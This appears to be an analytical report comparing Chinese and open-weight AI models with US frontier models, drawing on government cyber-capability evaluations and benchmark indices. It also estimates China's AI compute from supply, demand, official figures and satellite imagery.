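The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag in hacking only, using 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest suit an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The institute also ran models ten times each on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers. This would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

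On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before. On the network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

That range does not cover V4 Pro's result on the network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in hacking even when it was new. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from few simulations and a model may stall on a long attack for reasons other than poor hacking skills. The institute and CAISI do agree on GLM-5.2, which both found hacked about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model released four months earlier.

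The institute compared the Chinese models with American models from before April 2026. That month, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. Its results do not predict how long Chinese labs will need to match those jumps.

In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. ThreatCluster's figures of 32% for Kimi K3 and 76% for the top American models come from this test, on which GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, which is the most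 serious kind of attack. The leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone gave it access to their networks. However, the simulation had no defenders, and the institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error.

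The gap between 32% and 76% could reflect a lag of only a few months, because the best American score was rising fast. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, earlier the same month, the best American model listed was Mythos Preview from April, with 57%, and GPT-5.5 had 41%. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that assessment and 24% in the later one. Still, the scores suggest that American models were ahead of Kimi K3's level on this test by early April, and so that the lag was at least three months. Measuring the full lag would require the scores of older American models.

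### One model with several lags

The size of the lag depends heavily on the index used, as estimates for Kimi K3 show. The day after the model came out, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, where its score of 155.5 fell between those of two American models released in February and March. scaling01 worked out the ECI score from the benchmark results available at the time.

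The estimated ECI score had a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Using Epoch's scores for the American models, that interval can be turned into months:

First American model above 153.9: GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025, 7.1 months before Kimi K3
First American model above 158.2: GPT-5.5, April 2026, 2.8 months before Kimi K3

So the evidence fits any lag from about three to seven months, and the bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months is too narrow. The wider range still excludes the Artificial Analysis result. scaling01 attributes the difference to that index's weighting, 58% of which goes to tests of software agents and short coding problems, and regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Chinese labs are strong in these areas. On Epoch's much harder mathematics test, FrontierMath, early results put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

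scaling01 also separates two meanings of "behind". The lags so far look backward, to when the leader had the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. By extending the trend in Chinese ECI scores, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The trend for Moonshot alone gives about eight and a half months. These are forecasts from a straight line through a few points, and they would fail if progress changed speed. But an official who wants to know how long defenders have before a new hacking skill spreads needs the forward-looking figure, and the published lags are mostly backward-looking.

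| Evaluator | Models that trail | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–25 | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Benchmarks in four fields | About 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
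| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The table does not show whether the gap is shrinking, because the tests change from row to row. The last two rows are for the same model on the same day.

### Why "2.7%" means almost nothing

The figure of 2.7% in Stanford's AI Index comes from Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations do. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, and the difference is 2.7% of the lower rating:

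(1,503 − 1,464) / 1,464 ≈ 2.7%

The percentage is meaningless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every model without changing its predictions about how people will vote. The same two models would then have 503 and 464 points, and the American lead would be 8.4%. If Arena added 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 1.6%. Celsius temperatures have the same problem, since 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The ECI's zero is arbitrary too, so expressing an ECI gap as a percentage is also meaningless.

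Only the difference of 39 points has a meaning. On a chess-style scale, it gives the probability that a voter will prefer the leading model:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556

People would choose the American model about 56% of the time and the Chinese one about 44%. This advantage is small, but it reflects the preferences of voters, who mostly ask questions that several models can answer well. By July the gap on that test had closed, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking. In the same month, however, Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

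Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap has a better basis, because LiveBench, the test behind it, marks answers as right or wrong, so a score of zero means no right answers. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. But DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more. Near the top of a scale, a small gap in scores can mean a large gap in failures, which matter more to anyone who wants to leave a model working alone. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

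Scores from the same index may not be comparable after the index changes. In August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both had 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three behind Claude Opus 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In November the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points. Moonshot's models had not got worse; Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis had changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The American lead is now 18 points, partly because of new American models and partly because of the new tests.

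### Errors that make the gap look too small or too large

Saturated benchmarks, on which all the best models get nearly everything right, hide differences between them. CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 14 times V4 Pro's. On questions where V4 Pro scores 97%, that ratio would give GPT-5.5 99.8%, a difference of under three points. One of CAISI's mathematics tests has 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by more than that. Such tests make up a fifth of the weight in CAISI's evaluation and narrow the measured gap between the two countries' models.

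Leaked test questions also usually make the gap look smaller than it is, if the trailing model is trained harder on public tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers concentrate on public scores. V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because PortBench may be harder and so reveal differences that an easier test would hide.

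Poor set-up, by contrast, makes the lag look larger. A model needs suitable instructions, software tools and settings to do its best, and testers usually know the American models better. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used the prompt, but a tester who did not know about it would have overstated the lag. UK AISI says that it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly.

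The measured gap also depends on how each attempt is limited. UK AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the same money, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for each one with the American model. A test with equal spending would probably show a shorter lag.

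Unreleased models could make the published lag too short or too long. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, though scaling01 warns that it may not have been the same version. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, only in June. If a Chinese model reached this level at the end of 2026, it would be about ten months behind counting from February, but less than seven counting from June. Chinese labs also hold models back. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the risk of hacking. But scaling01 thinks American labs hold back stronger models for longer, which would make the published lag too short.

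The institutes also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Most outsiders cannot use the models in that state, so the American lead in hacking is smaller for a criminal choosing between public models than it was in the tests.

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, though analysts often treat them as the same. The two were similar in 2026 because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch found that open models trailed by an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025, less than half the Chinese lag over roughly the same period. This is probably in part because Meta, an American company, was publishing strong open models for much of that time. An open-weight comparison would also miss China's closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

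A single average also hides large differences between skills. When CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The item response formula cannot represent this difference because it gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. An analyst interested in hacking should use a lag measured on hacking tasks, even though it is less precise because it relies on fewer tests.

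The meaning of a month also changes. scaling01 puts the rate of progress in software engineering at a doubling about every four months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. If the leader doubles that length every seven months, a seven-month lag means that its models can handle tasks twice as long as the follower's. If it doubles every four months, the same lag means tasks more than three times as long:

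2^(7/7) = 2
2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4

If a country stays seven months behind while progress speeds up, the gap in capability between its best models and the leader's grows. If progress speeds up enough, a country can cut its lag from ten months to six and be no closer in capability. An assessment that tracks the gap over several years should give both the lag in months and the difference in scores on a fixed scale.

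## Estimating how much computing power a country holds

How fast Chinese labs can close a gap in models depends partly on how many chips they can use, and nobody publishes a reliable figure for that. Analysts can make a supply-side estimate, by adding up the chips a country has obtained from every source, or a demand-side estimate, by calculating how many chips its AI systems need for the work they do. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published one of each for China. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

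### Adding up the chips from each source

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria makes a supply-side estimate by adding up legally imported chips, smuggled chips, chips designed by Chinese companies, and chips abroad that Chinese companies can use remotely.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial reports |
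| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments and press reports, fed into a simulation |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Chinese companies' reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known projects and tenders, fed into a simulation |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Most of Zakaria's unit counts come from Epoch AI, which estimates Nvidia's output by dividing the company's quarterly AI revenue among chip models, using estimated prices. Epoch AI then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation by October 2025.

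American export rules allowed China different chips at different times, so the conversion to H100e matters a great deal. Until October 2023 Nvidia could sell China the H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. After that it sold the much slower H20:

H800: 116,423 chips × 1 ≈ 116,000 H100e
H20: 1,495,352 chips × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100e

China bought 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s provided only twice as much compute, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). This measure understates how well the H20 runs models, because the chip has fast memory.

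Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designs, and nine smaller companies account for the rest. The estimate has a wide range partly because it is unclear how to convert Huawei's chips into H100e. "Chinese" refers only to who designed the chips. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

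The largest part, compute rented abroad, is also the least certain. Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown quantity from a set range, repeats this many thousands of times and records the totals. The inputs included a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, and projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A final multiplier allows for undiscovered rentals. All four big American cloud companies declined to tell him what share of their compute serves Chinese customers.

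The delay in sending data over long distances probably makes little difference to large training runs on this rented compute, because the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same data centre. An engineer in Beijing only has to start the job and monitor it. Zakaria thinks the delay probably prevents Chinese labs from using the compute for such runs. A reader disagreed and thought Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a more likely obstacle.

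The range for the total is wider than it should be. Zakaria's limits are what one gets by adding up the lower ends of the four ranges, and then the upper ends:

395,000 + 193,500 + 560,000 + 600,000 ≈ 1.75 million
570,000 + 1,345,000 + 1,100,000 + 1,800,000 ≈ 4.8 million

China would hold as few as 1.75 million H100e only if all four parts were near their lowest plausible values at once, and the chance of that is much less than one in twenty. If the four errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of very roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The errors may not be fully independent, because a chip that disappears from a Malaysian data centre could be counted as smuggled, rented or both.

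### Estimating what smugglers brought in

A chip smuggled into China has to leave the legal supply chain, which is called diversion, and then reach a buyer there, usually through a reseller. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore estimates the total number of smuggled chips twice, once from diversion and once from resale.

The diversion estimate starts from public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up about 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips come to 111,000 H100e.

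Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also allows for false reports, and assumes that journalists and prosecutors have discovered about a quarter of all diversion. The midpoints of these assumptions roughly reproduce its result:

Known chips that reached China: (141,000 × 75% + 111,000 × 50% + 28,000 from other cases) × 80% ≈ 152,000
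If investigators found 25% of the total: 152,000 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000
If they found 10%: 152,000 / 0.10 ≈ 1.5 million
If they found 80%: 152,000 / 0.80 = 190,000

Epoch's full model gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide almost entirely because of the detection rate, which Epoch based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise. But one dealer may sell a few hundred chips a year and another more than ten thousand. The estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

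Epoch combines the two into a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its estimate is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips, because Epoch thinks half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation. Using Epoch's smuggling figure instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the Chinese total from 2.8 million to about 3.05 million.

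Trade records offer a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e. Some of these servers may also be in the indictments, so adding this figure to the others could count them twice.

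### Working back from the demand for computing

Nick Corvino made the other estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He lists the things China uses AI for, from chatbots to video recommendations and surveillance, and estimates the compute each one needs. The largest item in running models is business use, at about 50,000 H100e. Corvino had no Chinese data for this, so he began with OpenAI's statement that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 800,000 tokens per H100e-hour, that comes to:

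(200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion) / 800,000 / 8,760 hours ≈ 41,000 H100e

He added the other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones. With everything else included, he estimated that running China's models takes 237,000 H100e in continuous use.

For training, Corvino starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. He adds half again in case DeepSeek understated the figure, and then estimates how many runs, failed experiments and smaller projects other labs carry out. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumes that training chips are busy for four months a year, 80% of the time, which makes 2,336 hours per chip:

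Chips for running models, busy 55% of the time: 237,000 / 0.55 ≈ 431,000
Chips for training: 298 million / 2,336 ≈ 128,000
Minimum number of chips: ≈ 558,000 H100e
All chips, if 20% of the fleet is in use: 558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The last step multiplies the result by five because Corvino assumed a figure of 20%. He chose it after talking to people in the field, as the middle of a range from 10% to 30%, which gives a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. Choosing 25% would have given 2.2 million, and 15% would have given 3.7 million, so the close match with Zakaria's number is weak confirmation. A later ChinaTalk article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, gives the result of the two methods as "2.5 to 2.8 million", a much narrower range than either method supports.

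The step also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, and his reasons for such a low figure include training chips that sit idle between runs. But the 558,000 already allows for that idle time, and for the slack in chips that run models. Under his own definition, the 20% should apply to the chips actually at work:

237,000 + 298 million / 8,760 ≈ 271,000 H100e at work on average
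271,000 / 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

This is half of ChinaTalk's total and less than the supply-side count of chips inside China alone. The calculation works as published only if the 20% means the share of chips that are installed and available for use. Some evidence suggests that many chips in China are not. According to an earlier ChinaTalk article, China added at least a million AI chips in 2024, many of which ended up in scattered, low-quality data centres. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in November 2025 that use varied widely between centres and that those built by local governments in particular needed to become more useful. A share of 20% is harder to believe for the million H100e that companies rent abroad, since they are paying for it.

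Official figures on token use put more strain on the estimate. China's use reached 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025, the Fujian government (2026) reports, citing the head of the National Data Administration. A ChinaTalk reader calculated that this would require 7.3 million H100e, and Corvino's rate for business use gives the same answer:

140 trillion / 24 hours / 800,000 tokens per H100e-hour ≈ 7.3 million H100e

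That is about 30 times his figure for running all of China's models. But elsewhere he estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e, which implies a very different rate of 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, processing the official token count would take about 470,000 H100e. Casual questions probably go to smaller, cheaper models, so different rates make sense, but nobody outside the companies knows the mix. We therefore can't yet tell from token counts whether China has 1.4 million H100e or several times that.

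### Why China's share runs from 5% to 15%

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. ChinaTalk's own components, set against the 20 million H100e that it takes from Epoch as the world total, reproduce nearly the whole spread:

| What counts as China's | H100e | Share of 20 million | Closest published figure |
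|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% | Epoch, by owner: just over 5% |
| Plus other Chinese designs | 1.37 million | 6.8% | |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% | Epoch, by location: about 10% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% | ChinaTalk, by access: more than an eighth |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counted the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers owned at the end of 2025. It left out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the smaller Chinese brands. Some of the agreement in the table arises because Zakaria used Epoch's sales data, but the later rows depend on it less.

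The 10% comes from customs records and measures chips by location. It may include some smuggled chips, since Chinese customs recorded servers that Malaysia did not. Epoch's 72% for the United States is also a share by location. People could easily confuse it with Epoch's estimate that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute. The 71% includes chips those companies keep abroad but excludes chips owned by other American companies, so the total American share by ownership is higher.

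ChinaTalk's total measures access, and shares by access can add up to more than 100%. A chip in Johor that ByteDance rents from an American cloud company counts as Chinese by access, American by ownership and Malaysian by location. An analyst should count access to estimate who could train a large model next year. But a renter loses access when the contract ends or a government forbids it, so location is the better measure of what China could still use in a war.

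The 15% for China comes from a 2025 survey of about 500 AI clusters, led by the researcher Konstantin Pilz, which put the United States at 75%. Pilz's team estimated that the survey covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. The US Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data on clusters, treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. But the survey also missed most American clusters, so China's true share could be above or below 15%. The 15% is also the oldest of these figures, and Epoch says that China's share of ownership has been falling. ChinaTalk's 14% counts chips rented abroad, so its similarity to the 15% is a coincidence.

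Revisions can also change a country's estimated share. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated the total in its ownership data by about 1 million H100e, and on 30 April it added smuggled Nvidia chips. The current data should therefore show a higher Chinese share than the 5% that Epoch announced on 6 April and that people still quote. Using Stanford's world total of 17.1 million H100e instead of 20 million would put China's share at 16% in ChinaTalk's estimate.

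### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own figure for "intelligent computing power", measured in exaflops (EFLOPS), or quintillions of operations a second. The reported total was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*), 1,590 by the end of that year (CCPIT, 2026, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*) and 1,882 in March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*).

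These announcements do not say what kind of operation they count. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers but only 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, so the total for the end of 2025 has two readings:

If the operations are 8-bit: 1,590 quintillion / 1,979 trillion ≈ 0.8 million H100e
If they are 16-bit: 1,590 quintillion / 989 trillion ≈ 1.6 million H100e

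The 16-bit reading is more plausible. It is close to the 1.8 million H100e inside China in ChinaTalk's breakdown, whereas the 8-bit reading would be less than the computing power of the Chinese-designed chips alone. Huawei's 910C also has no native 8-bit mode, so a country that relies on it would naturally count in 16-bit.

The rise over time is harder to explain. If the totals are measured at 16-bit precision, China added about 0.8 million H100e in the second half of 2025. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in all of 2025, worth at most 0.6 million H100e, and Epoch's median estimate for smuggling that year is 0.48 million. Half a year of Huawei production and smuggling together comes to little more than 0.5 million. The two totals come from different agencies, so the doubling may partly reflect a wider count.

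The mismatch is even larger for an older target, from a government plan that CSET translated. The plan called for more than 300 EFLOPS of all computing by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. The figure for June 2025 was over seven times higher. China may have beaten its target, but the unit probably changed as well, perhaps from 32-bit operations, of which an H100 does only about 67 trillion a second. Analysts should find out which numerical precision each official figure is based on before drawing a growth curve through figures from different years.

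### What each country adds in a year

Stocks this young depend heavily on recent production. The forecast by Epoch AI that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 combines two gaps, since Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips and each would do much less arithmetic:

Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 H100e each ≈ 0.88 million H100e
Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 H100e each ≈ 23 million H100e

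Nvidia would therefore sell more compute in 2026 than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If China added only Huawei chips that year and the rest of the world added only Nvidia chips, the compute inside China would grow from 1.8 million to 2.7 million H100e, but China's share of the world total would fall from 9% to about 6%. Google's chips would lower that share further, while imports, smuggling or other Chinese brands would raise it.

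As with drones, the scarcest input sets the output, and for Huawei this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. Processors are less of a problem. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, could produce tens of millions a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how little of the HBM is Chinese:

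| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese-made |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from a stockpile and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Two-thirds of the chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depend on foreign memory. Epoch expects the stockpile that Chinese companies built before American restrictions took effect to run out during 2026. It calls its smuggling estimate speculative because it inferred the quantities from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors.

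To show what would happen with Chinese HBM alone, Epoch splits Nvidia's advantage into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the compute it pairs with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200 times the output
2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100 times the output

Chinese memory makers catch up quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so Huawei's share stays at about 1% in 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied, which Epoch considers implausible, its share would reach about 11%.

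The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, gets a similar result for 2026 from more generous assumptions. It assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still estimates that Huawei's compute would equal only 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. Both estimates compare Huawei with Nvidia alone. A comparison of national output would also have to include Google's chips for the United States and those of companies such as Cambricon for China.

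Corvino's demand method fails when used for forecasting. If China's use of AI grows fivefold in 2026, which he takes as the recent global rate, and 20% of the fleet stays in use, China would need about 11 million H100e by December. Huawei's output for the year is less than a tenth of that. Chinese companies will have to use their existing chips much more intensively or rent far more abroad, or much of the demand will go unmet.

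### What satellites show at Horinger

Satellite images of large data centres give outsiders a check on the sales figures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, held about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and could supply 170 megawatts (MW) to its computing equipment. Epoch looked for finished buildings, moving cooling fans and, at one building, parked cars, and combined this evidence with company statements and the properties of Huawei's chips.

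The largest data centre by compute, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW that month, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026):

Compute: 81,000 / 1,112,000 ≈ 7%
Power: 170 / 946 ≈ 18%

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity for each H100e, so comparing Chinese and American data centres by megawatts makes China look stronger than comparing them by compute. Ranking sites by power instead of compute also changes which one is largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in November, at 1,037 MW. An undated Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 ahead again at 1,246 MW. If that figure is the newer one, Horinger's 7% is already too high.

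A single site is also a poor guide to a country's total computing power. Horinger's 81,000 H100e is less than a twentieth of the total that ChinaTalk's count implies for China. The size of a single site does help in judging whether China can put enough good chips in one place for a very large training run, which a national total does not show.

### If Taiwan stopped making chips

Estimates based on chip output hold only if the factories keep working. A blockade of Taiwan or a war there could stop TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. It traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and models a disruption in Taiwan and a break in trade between China and the United States.

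The estimate covers semiconductors throughout the economy, including those in cars and washing machines, and the result for AI chips alone could be the reverse. Nearly all of Nvidia's output depends on TSMC, while Huawei's newest chips depend mostly on SMIC. A halt in Taiwanese chip production might therefore slow the growth of American computing power far more than that of Chinese computing power.

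The existing stock of chips would then matter much more than new production. If the world total is 20 million H100e, Epoch's shares of 72% and 10% would give the United States about 14.4 million and China 2 million. If American production stopped completely and Huawei kept making 0.9 million a year, China would need about 14 years to catch up, and most of today's chips would be obsolete long before then. The American lead in compute would probably survive a crisis lasting a year or two.

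### Questions to ask of any compute figure

1. Does it count chips by location, ownership or access? For China, the choice can move the share from about 6% to 14%.
2. Does it include smuggled chips, and whose estimate does it use? The plausible range for China is wider than all its legal imports.
3. Does the world total cover the same kinds of chip as the national one? A count of Nvidia chips alone leaves out most of Google's compute.
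4. What date does it describe? At the growth rate Stanford reports, the world's stock rises by about 80% in six months.
5. Is it a stock, a year's output or a plan? Horinger's projected 141,000 H100e for 2028 is a plan.
6. What unit does it use? Chips, megawatts, exaflops and H100e can each give a different ratio between the same two countries, and exaflops mean little without the number of bits.
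7. Has anyone switched the chips on? Sales figures include chips still on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI notes that installation alone can take weeks or months, and ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that had burned out.
8. Where does the range come from? Adding up the extremes of several ranges makes the total look more uncertain than it is, while quoting two medians as a range hides most of the uncertainty.
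9. Do the estimates that agree share any data? Two totals that both rely on Epoch's sales figures are not independent evidence.

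## Estimating how much AI a country can run at once

A country's inference capacity, meaning how many copies of a model it can run at once, depends on the arithmetic speed that H100e measures, but also on how fast its chips can move data out of memory and how efficient the model is. A chip total alone therefore does not show this capacity. Inference capacity matters because each copy can do the work of an analyst or a hacker. Once two countries both have models that can find software flaws, the one that can run a million copies will search far more software than the one that can run ten thousand, even with a slightly worse model.

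### Why memory matters

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, which is mostly arithmetic, the chips process all the input at once and store intermediate results in memory so they don't have to process the same text again. During decoding, they produce the output one token at a time, fetching the model's parameters and those stored results for each token. Decoding is mostly fetching, so its speed usually depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move from its memory to its processors each second.

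Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes (TB) a second. Suppose B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. If the chips reached their theoretical speeds:

Time for arithmetic: 1.5 milliseconds × B
Time for moving data: 869 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × B

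The 869 milliseconds is the time it takes to fetch the parameters 1,000 times, and all the users share it. The chips can do arithmetic while they wait for data, so the longer of the two times determines the speed. Memory limits the rack up to about 870 users, and arithmetic limits it beyond that. The rack would produce about 1,150 tokens a second with one user and about 670,000 with 870. A country therefore gets much more output from chips in busy data centres than from the same chips scattered among many small users.

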